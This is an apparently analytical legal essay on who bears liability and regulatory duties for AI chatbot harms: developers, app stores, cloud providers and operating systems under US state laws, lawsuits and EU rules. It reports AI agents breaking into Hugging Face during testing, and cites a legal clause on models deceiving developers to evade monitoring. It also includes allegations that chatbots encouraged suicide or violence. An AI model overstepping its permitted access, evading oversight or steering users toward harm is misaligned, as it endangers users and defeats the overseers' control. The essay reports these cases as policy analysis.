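In February 2026, a California court brought together twelve private suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them based on the plaintiffs' motion, which gives only their side. Five of the eight concern deaths, and two of the people who died were minors. In four cases, the plaintiffs rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. They argue that breaking this law would count as negligence,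 so they wouldn't need to prove separately what a careful chatbot company would have done.

The Raines also make a strict liability claim, arguing that ChatGPT didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site. In another case, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin link his mental illness and suicide to an upgrade of ChatGPT to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Proof that an earlier version was safer would be strong evidence that OpenAI had a feasible alternative, but his parents would still have to show that the alternative would probably have saved him.

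Suits over a user's violence against someone else raise a further difficulty, because the user's crime comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's injury. A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people, including Tiru Chabba. Chabba's widow alleges that ChatGPT told the accused gunman what would attract national attention, and that it either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat.

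OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it added that a chatbot company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their suits, and by November 25 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The eventual ruling will probably be more relevant to catastrophic misuse than any of the suicide cases, because it should address whether a developer has to protect strangers from its users.

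James Gates, of North Carolina, has brought a similar suit. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to poison him, with doses calibrated to his weight. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* reports that OpenAI told CBS News it had banned the user and given information to the police. Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against his wife in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Gates can still sue because a civil claim requires less proof than a prosecution, but he will have to prove a crime that prosecutors thought they couldn't prove.

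### What the states are claiming

After opening a criminal investigation (Faegre Drinker, *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments*, 2026), Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In a statement, the state's attorney general accused them of having "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (quoted in Kampmark, *Defective Products*, 2026).

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Their main claim, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better treated as one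 argument made in several courts than as independent findings. Texas brought a similar case later that month, according to *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (The Post Newspaper, 2026).

Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight states did not wait for federal AI rules. Consumer law is useful to them because a state can usually challenge a misleading claim without proving that the product caused a particular death. It can often also ask a court to order changes to a company's conduct, which may protect people who haven't yet been harmed. But a company can avoid a deception claim by promising less about safety, without making its chatbot any less dangerous.

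These suits also come closest to the larger risks. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa separately sues over the company's testing of autonomous agents. According to *Osm států USA žaluje OpenAI*, from the Czech broadcaster ČT24, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and had found nothing comparable to the July incident since.

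The closest trial verdict comes from a social media case. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict shows that a jury can blame a digital service's design for a psychological injury. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a product, because the finding of negligence didn't depend on that question. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 clarifies the law even less, though Bernard and Hendrix think it may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI.

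### When a partner may have to pay

Garcia sued Google even though Google didn't run Character.AI. She argued first that Google had supplied a component. In Florida, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had invented its underlying model while working at Google, and that Google later supplied specialised chips the app couldn't have existed without. Conway said merely using technology similar to Google's published research wouldn't be enough, but she found the allegations as a whole could support liability.

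Garcia's second argument was that Google had aided and abetted a wrong. For this, she had to allege that Google actually knew about the wrong and gave substantial help. To support the claim that it knew, she pointed out that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that its own researchers had studied how such systems might mislead users. On substantial help, Conway contrasted the case with Twitter v. Taamneh, a 2023 Supreme Court case in which victims of terrorism had sued Twitter over the Islamic State's use of its platform. The Islamic State had used the same services as everyone else, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

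The distinction should reassure ordinary cloud companies, since routine services don't count as substantial help. But the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also required actual knowledge, and carelessness or recklessness in not knowing isn't enough. A cloud company that investigates a customer and finds something alarming is therefore more exposed to this kind of claim than one that never checks, which gives companies a reason to avoid the scrutiny that Heim and colleagues want from them.

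The estate of Suzanne Adams, aged 83, sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI in December 2025. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself that August, allegedly after ChatGPT persuaded him that she was spying on him. Litigation Conferences' *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Update* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first American wrongful death claim to link AI to a homicide. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o in 2024 knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short.

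No court has ruled on that allegation. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out the separate suit by Soelberg's own estate, but he decided only that it could proceed alongside the Adams case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If the claim against Microsoft succeeds, partners would have a reason to insist on proper testing, but also a reason to stay off joint safety boards, where they might learn things that a plaintiff could use against them.

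### App stores have the strongest immunity

Apple's and Google's stores both carried Character.AI, which was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024. But the arguments against Google that Conway accepted were about its models and cloud services. Section 230 helps explain why plaintiffs would prefer those arguments. An app store offers other companies' products, so its position looks much closer than OpenAI's to that of Facebook carrying a user's post.

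In Diep v. Apple, users sued after losing cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app from the App Store. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that Section 230 barred their claims that Apple should have kept the app out. It didn't bar claims about Apple's assurances that the store was safe, because Apple had made those statements itself. Stores therefore increase their exposure to such claims when they advertise their vigilance.

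Courts have also hesitated to shield app stores from liability when they handle money. Players of casino-style games sued Apple and Google, alleging that the companies profited from illegal gambling. In 2022, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 protected the companies for offering and promoting the games, but not for processing payments for virtual chips. He reached the same conclusion about payments in 2025 and allowed the companies to appeal immediately. Both rulings were on motions, before anyone had proved that the games were illegal.

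A victim of a nudify app might use the same argument, since the stores take a commission on sales inside these apps. The comparison is inexact because buying chips in the casino cases was itself part of the alleged gambling, whereas buying a subscription to a photo editor is lawful even if the customer later misuses the editor. The San Francisco city attorney has demanded that the stores remove such apps, but a store can comply without a court deciding whether it had to.

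Both exceptions would be of little use in a suit against a store that carried a chatbot capable of helping with a weapon. An attacker may pay nothing through the store, and the victims will probably not have relied on Apple's statements about safety. Under current law, the store would have a good chance of getting the suit dismissed.

### Whether this law would work for a catastrophe

If someone released a pathogen with a chatbot's help and the survivors sued the chatbot's developer, they would first have to overcome the argument that the attacker alone was to blame. American courts don't always accept that argument. Under a widely used rule, a crime doesn't excuse a careless company if the likelihood of that crime is what made its conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its doors unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar.

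Here the survivors might do better than the plaintiffs in Florida. OpenAI says that it couldn't have predicted one man's shooting. That would be much harder to say about a biological attack, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish thresholds for that danger and test their models against them. But a developer that expected to lose in court because of its own safety reports might write fewer or vaguer ones.

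Causation would be harder. The survivors would need to show that the attack would probably have failed without the chatbot. In cases about toxic chemicals, courts have sometimes looked for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. The reason is arithmetic. If a chatbot multiplies the rate of success by *r*, the share of successful attacks that happened because of it is

1 − 1/*r*,

which exceeds one half only when *r* is greater than 2. Hong and colleagues estimated that novices did 1.42 times as well on a typical laboratory task with chatbots. If that were also the effect on attacks, the chatbot would be responsible for only about 30% of the successful ones, and each group of survivors would lose. With the 4.16-fold improvement that Zhang and colleagues found in written and computer-based tasks, the share would be about 76%, and they would win.

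Neither study measured attacks, and a court wouldn't have to rely on averages. A chat log might show that the attacker had been stuck for months until the model corrected a mistake. But an attacker who used an open-weight model at home might leave no log.

If the survivors won, the developer might not have enough money to compensate them all. If a million people died, the developer with $10 billion in the earlier example could pay each victim's family $10,000, before legal costs.

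The courts would also take years. Almost two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement with his mother, in a case with one victim and a complete record of his messages. A company that expects to pay damages later may still take care now, but companies usually learn what to expect from earlier cases. A manufacturer can improve its product after the first few people are hurt and sue, whereas the first lawsuit over a pandemic would come after the harm that the law was supposed to prevent.

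One possible remedy is to charge more for near misses. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of one too large for anyone to pay for. The developer in the earlier example ignores $90 million of expected harm a year because it couldn't pay for it. If its models cause three related near misses a year, a court could add

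$90 million ÷ 3 = $30 million

to the damages in each. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the disaster's probability, as long as the same safeguards also prevent near misses.

This idea deals with the delay and the developer's limited means, and the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event it might apply to. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual damages, and that a jury may not use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. An extra $30 million for an incident that cost its victim $1 million would probably break both rules. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, which even experts can't do reliably.

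### How far liability should reach

The argument for broad liability is that developers profit from their models, know more about them than anyone else, and decide when to release them. If victims bear the losses when models fail, a developer can gain from a release that does more harm than good. Broad liability would also spare judges from deciding which safeguards were reasonable in a field that changes every few months. SCOCAblog makes a related argument about social media, that California's courts adapted consumer protection to new technology a century ago and could do so again by treating platform features as products.

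The reply is that a developer, like the cloud company that might drop a useful chatbot, would pay for the harm but receive only a small part of the benefit. In an invented example, a million people ask a chatbot about a medicine. The answers are worth an average of $100 each, or $100 million in total, but ten people misunderstand them and suffer injuries that cost $5 million each, or $50 million in total. The public is $50 million better off. If the developer earns 5 cents per answer, it makes $50,000 and might owe $50 million, so it will refuse to answer anyone. Goldman's blog raises the possibility that lawsuits will "extinguish the AI industry". That seems unlikely for companies as large as OpenAI, but chatbots seem very likely to refuse more questions.

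This reply is strong for questions about medicines, and it is essentially the concern behind the mushroom case. A negligence rule is a reasonable compromise there because it would let careful developers keep answering. The reply is much weaker for detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Few people have a legitimate need for such help, developers can vet those who do, and a single bad answer could outweigh an enormous number of useful ones. It would make sense to regulate that narrow group of answers more strictly than everything else a chatbot says. A legislature could draw that line in advance, but judges are poorly placed to do so because they must decide one dispute at a time under general rules about products and negligence.

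## Which duties the law places on developers and which on platforms

Several American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk that regulate the companies that train frontier models. Other state laws require app stores and operating systems to help protect children. Most of these statutes assign disaster prevention to developers and the protection of minors to platforms, but lawmakers have often proposed a different division, and the European Union has adopted one.

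### What frontier developers have to do

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It is milder than SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Goodwin, 2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

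A large developer must publish a safety framework covering its capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security and internal use of models. It must publish a report on each new model by the day of release, including a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

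Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. The law doesn't set how safe a model has to be. A large developer that published its safety report weeks after releasing a frontier model, as Google and xAI did in 2025, would now be breaking the law. But a developer can change a commitment in its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and it didn't forbid the change.

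The definition of a critical safety incident also has gaps. Theft of a model or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so any duty to report that attack would probably depend on the clause about deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking a test, but a regulator could reply that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception.

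In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one the state finally adopted. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that the developer had found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState. The governor signed the act that December on condition that it be changed, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no longer contains the ban on release. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for its first violation, instead of $10 million, and up to $3 million for each later one, instead of $30 million.

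New York's remaining duties are close to California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. From January 1, 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing details of its owners and contacts with that office. The office charges developers for its costs and can add further reporting rules. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a disaster, so it could still blame the attacker, a deployer or a cloud company.

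Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and went further than the other two states by requiring independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the report. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves time to build the necessary expertise.

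The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has done what the law requires, which largely means following its own framework. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore get a good report. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient.

The EU's AI Act demands more of developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and mitigate those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Because mitigation is a duty in itself, the European Commission can find a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer followed its own framework. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI,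 Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later | August 2, 2025; fines a year later |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
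| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small. In the earlier example, a developer gained $12 million a year by being careless. One violation pursued in all three states would cost it at most $3 million. New York acting alone would have to establish five violations to wipe out the gain, with fines of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million. The main penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report an incident but faces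 no fine under those clauses for failing to do so.

None of the three state laws lets victims sue over a violation, but victims can still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability suit because each legislature left existing remedies in place.

### Age checks at the app store

Utah, Texas and Louisiana each enacted an App Store Accountability Act in 2025. In Texas, the store must establish a user's age category when the user opens an account. If the user is a minor, the store must link the account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for downloads and purchases. It then passes the age category to the app's developer. The developer must give the app an age rating and tell the store about significant changes. A 15-year-old would need a parent's consent to install ChatGPT but could still open its website without it.

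As originally enacted, the main duties in Utah's act were to begin in May 2026 and those in Louisiana's in July. Utah's act also allowed families to sue from December 31, 2026, for at least $1,000 per violation. The Texas act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it the week before. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door, and concluded that it probably violated the First Amendment. Texas appealed, and the fate of similar laws may depend on whether higher courts accept his reasoning.

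California took a lighter approach in its Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), enacted in 2025 and effective January 1, 2027. Operating system providers must ask for a birthdate or age when someone sets up an account, and give the user's age bracket to any app that requests it. The law doesn't require users to show identification or parents to approve downloads. Developers must request the age bracket and use it to comply with other laws, and they can't later claim they didn't know it.

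California's *Civil Code section 1798.503* sets a penalty of up to $7,500 per affected child for a company that intentionally breaks AB 1043. A violation affecting 134 children could therefore cost slightly more than the $1 million maximum for breaking a duty under SB 53. The comparison is a little unfair, because SB 53 penalises failures of paperwork and process before any catastrophe has happened. Still, an age signal reaches millions of children, so AB 1043 gives a platform a far stronger financial reason to comply than SB 53 gives a developer. Operating system providers and app stores that try in good faith to comply aren't liable for a wrong signal or for what a developer does with it.

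### Who should check a child's age

Thayer, in *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products*, argues that app stores should check users' ages because "almost all aspects of the digital ecosystem go through two companies", Apple and Google. Judges had blocked several laws that made websites check ages, partly because the checks would also keep adults from lawful material. Thayer thinks a check at the store avoids this problem. He is defending his own group's idea, since his organisation, the Digital Progress Institute, helped design the App Store Accountability Act.

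Thayer's argument is attractive in practice because a parent could confirm a child's age once instead of proving it to dozens of apps. His legal argument looks weaker. He relies on a federal judge in Arkansas who pointed out that iPhones already let parents restrict apps, but Apple offers those tools by choice, and the judge's remark doesn't establish that a state can require them. Pitman's ruling went against Thayer's expectation that the act would survive a First Amendment challenge. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check ages, so checks by individual services may be easier to defend than Thayer suggests.

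*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends keeping the main legal responsibility with app developers under laws that require safer settings for young people. The recommendation does not extend to laws that keep young people out altogether. Developers design the features that cause harm, including those of chatbots, and only developers can change them. A chatbot company could let a 14-year-old get homework help while turning off romantic role-play, whereas an app store can only allow or block the whole app. Winecoff and Cooper compare the developer to a restaurant, which is responsible for serving safe food even though farmers and distributors supply the ingredients.

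One objection is that thousands of small developers would have to collect sensitive information. Winecoff and Cooper reply that the law could cover only services with many users or especially high risks. They would also let a developer rely on an age signal from the phone, as long as the developer remained responsible for its legal duties. If lawmakers want to involve a platform, they prefer the operating system to the app store, because every app runs on an operating system, but some don't come from a store. They worry that making app stores essential for age checks would strengthen Apple's and Google's control over the market. They attribute much of the political interest in app store age checks to lobbying by online services, above all Meta, which would prefer that others check ages.

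Any age check creates a privacy risk, even if an app receives only a broad age category. If a user's category changes from 13–15 on March 3 to 16–17 on March 4, the change reveals the user's exact date of birth. An advertiser could combine that date with location or browsing records to identify the person. Winecoff and Cooper would therefore have the operating system send an age signal only when an app requests it and has a legal reason to use it. They also want lawmakers to require, where feasible, cryptographic methods that let a phone prove its user is over 18 without revealing anything else.

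For chatbots, their case is stronger than Thayer's, because the danger often depends on how a conversation develops after installation. A store check is more useful for an app that no child should have at all, such as a nudify app, but it fails if the developer lies about what the app does. The dispute has no bearing on catastrophic misuse by adults.

### Where the division breaks down

Developers have duties to protect children and other vulnerable users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses. For a company that both trains a model and offers it as a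 companion, this law on individual harm is stricter in this respect than SB 53, under which only the attorney general can seek penalties.

Winecoff and Cooper list several earlier laws that also require online services themselves to check users' ages, including Britain's Online Safety Act and Australia's minimum age for social media. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms that host users' posts to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty applies to a social network such as X, where pictures made by Grok circulated, but not to an app store merely because it offers the X app.

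Few American laws require platforms to prevent a catastrophe, and one possible example may be accidental. New York and Illinois allow a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who deploys a large frontier model in the state without the required filing. Both define deploying as making a model available to others, as cloud companies do. Read literally, the clause could apply to a cloud company that offered a model whose developer hadn't filed. A court might well decide that it covers only developers, since only they have to file. Even on the wider reading, the penalty would be only $365,000 a year.

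Lawmakers have also tried to regulate cloud companies more directly. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required them to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut those customers off. The federal proposal for identity checks never took effect either. The American division of duties therefore reflects vetoes and unfinished rules as well as a judgement about who can best prevent harm.

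The EU gives large platforms much broader duties. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks connected with its service every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The assessment must cover public health and public security as well as children's safety. Apple's and Google's app stores have been subject to these rules since 2023. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

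A chatbot that helped people make biological weapons would appear to be a risk to public security, so a very large app store arguably has to consider it. But regulators have concentrated on more visible problems. In October 2025, the European Commission asked Apple and Google how they kept harmful apps, including nudify apps, away from children. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network. Because X and Grok's developer belong to the same group, the Commission could examine an AI product through the platform's duties.

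### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also changes who pays for harm. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre, and someone injured by defective software doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and older products remain under the previous rules. It excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

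Suppose a small company sells a health app built on OpenAI's model, and a defect in the model injures a customer. The app's maker is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. OpenAI may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The customer could claim the full amount from either company, and the two could then argue over how to divide it.

The store that sold the app is much better protected. It can be liable if it presents the app so that an ordinary consumer would think the store, or somebody under its control, is the supplier. Even then, it generally avoids liability if it names a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. The directive therefore gives stores little reason to test the apps they sell, though they have good reason to know who is behind each one.

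The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant documents. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's claim is probably true, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. These rules would help families in suits like those against OpenAI, because the families have to explain what happened inside a model they can't inspect.

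But European judges will have to decide whether a bad answer is a defect in the software or bad information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though a reader was hurt by following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The case is similar to the American one about mushrooms, and chatbot makers will probably rely on it in the same way.

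The directive would deal with some of the problems that survivors of a catastrophe would face in an American court. It doesn't cap total damages, and a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes merely because someone else, such as an attacker, also contributed to the harm. But only people can claim, not companies, and they can't claim for property used only for work, so a cyberattack that cost businesses $1 billion might lead to very few claims. A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. Even successful claimants won't be paid in full if the developer doesn't have enough money.

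### Bills that would move the line

Before it enacted SB 315, Illinois considered a very different approach in SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land. Under the bill's central provision, as summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer that met certain conditions would not be liable for critical harms that it hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that these harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

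To qualify, a company would have to follow the EU's safety and security requirements or agree on requirements with a federal agency. It would also have to publish those requirements and a transparency report. Cutinello, who reported these conditions, called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". Wired reported that OpenAI supported the bill and that policy experts considered it more extreme than others the company had backed.

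A shield of this kind reasonably rewards developers for accepting outside standards, and it makes liability more predictable for those that meet them. But the threshold would have produced strange results. Families could have sued a careless developer for negligence if it contributed to an accident that killed 99 people, but not if the accident killed 100. A developer that can't pay for a whole disaster already has too little incentive to prevent one, and SB 3444 would have removed most of the incentive that remained.

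Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. It had gone to a Senate committee on February 18, and PPC Land reported that the latest committee deadline was April 24. The law Illinois did enact contains no such shield and expressly preserves existing rights and remedies.

Other Illinois lawmakers wanted developers to address both catastrophic harm and harm to children. Fortune describes a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, from Representative Daniel Didech, would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a single plan for public safety and child protection. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which covers only catastrophic risk, and Didech spoke at its signing.

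Several bills in Congress would also put more duties on developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers for unreasonably dangerous designs. A deployer would take on the developer's liability if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a federal testing programme before releasing them. A developer that released a system without taking part could owe at least $1 million a day, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The same two senators' GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors, which makes the developer responsible for protecting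 children instead of the app store.

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the administration can challenge the law in court, and Congress can override it. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's departures from California's rules are in tension with the administration's wish for one national law.

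AI companies fairly complain that they must meet different deadlines for reporting the same incident. The states have partly dealt with this by allowing regulators to accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of their own. Illinois would do so only if the federal scheme also required independent audits. The public would therefore lose little protection under a national law that was at least as strict, but if a national law removed the state duties without replacing them, only their own promises and the threat of lawsuits would constrain American developers.

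### What the White House accord adds

The most prominent federal measure for now is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

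The accord's main advantage is speed. Developers have until December 31, 2026, to hire auditors, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. The accord also applies nationwide and includes Nvidia, whose chip sales aren't covered by the state laws on frontier developers. But if a company chooses a friendly auditor, ignores the findings or withdraws, the government can't fine it under the accord or stop it from releasing a model.

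The promise could still have some legal effect. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and states can sue companies that mislead consumers. A developer would therefore take a greater legal risk by falsely claiming to have passed an audit than by openly refusing to have one.

The table lists the main duties in the laws above and in the federal rule on renting out chips. It leaves out bills, the accord and the ordinary duty to pay for harm caused by negligence. Some laws apply only to companies above a certain size.

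| Company | Catastrophic harm | Individual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents (California, New York, Illinois). Have a yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028). Assess and reduce systemic risk (EU) | Protect users of companion chatbots (California). Pay for defective software or components (EU) |
| Deployer | No duty under the three state laws unless it also trains a frontier model | Protect users of companion chatbots; use age signals (California). Pay for defective software (EU) |
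| App store | Assess and reduce risks to public security and health (EU) | Check ages and obtain parental consent (Utah, Louisiana, and Texas if the courts allow it). Assess and reduce risks to children (EU) |
| Operating system | No specific duty | Ask for the user's age and signal it to apps (California, from 2027) |
| Cloud provider | Obtain a licence in some cases before supplying computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries (US) | Act on notices about illegal material it hosts (EU) |
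| Model host | No specific duty in the three state laws | Act on notices about illegal material it hosts (EU) |

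## Whether protection by platforms is healthy or a sign of failed government

American law gives app stores and cloud companies few duties to prevent a catastrophe, so a platform that acts against a dangerous AI product is usually enforcing its own rules. Some people welcome this as an extra layer of protection. Others object that private companies shouldn't decide what the public may use, and that they do so only because governments haven't.

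### The case for protection by platforms

A platform can act quickly and in many countries at once. A legislature needs months or years to pass a law, which usually applies only within its own borders. When Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026, people elsewhere could still use it, even to make pictures of Indonesians. After Apple made xAI change the Grok app, iPhone users around the world got the new version.

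A platform can also catch what a developer has missed or chosen to ignore. A developer judges its own model while its rivals are trying to release theirs first. If Apple delays another company's chatbot for a week, Apple loses much less than the developer does. Some cloud companies are less independent because they own large stakes in the developers they serve.

Supporters also argue that responsibility should come with power and profit. Apple decides which apps most iPhone owners can install, takes a share of what they spend, and defends this control as a safety measure. Fast Company reported that Tim Cook, as Apple's chief executive, argued the store would become "a toxic mess" without it. The senators who complained about Grok used the same defence against the company.

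This argument is hard to rebut. If Apple justifies its control as a way to protect people, it can't treat protection as optional. But the argument covers only harms that Apple can recognise.

### The case against it

Opponents mainly object that platforms are unaccountable. Apple writes its store's rules, interprets them, investigates breaches and imposes the penalties. In a democracy, separate bodies do these jobs, and voters can replace some of the people in charge. iPhone owners have no such vote, and in most countries they can't use another app store.

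Kate Klonick, an American law professor, studied this kind of private government in *The New Governors* (2018), an article on how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube decide which posts to remove. She found that trained staff applied detailed rules, in a system that borrowed much from American law. The companies had a commercial reason to meet users' expectations, because unhappy users might leave. But users had little part in making the rules and few ways to hold the companies to account. The threat of leaving is even weaker against an app store, since an iPhone owner who wants a different store usually has to buy another phone.

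App stores also weren't built for this work. Interviewed in *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, calls them "informal or private governance regulators". He says reviewers' pay "depends on getting apps in the door", and cites figures showing that Apple's reviewers have about 13 minutes per app. Evidence in a 2023 court case put the average on Samsung's store at six minutes. A reviewer who used all 13 minutes to try 20 prompts would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations (1 − 0.9999²⁰).

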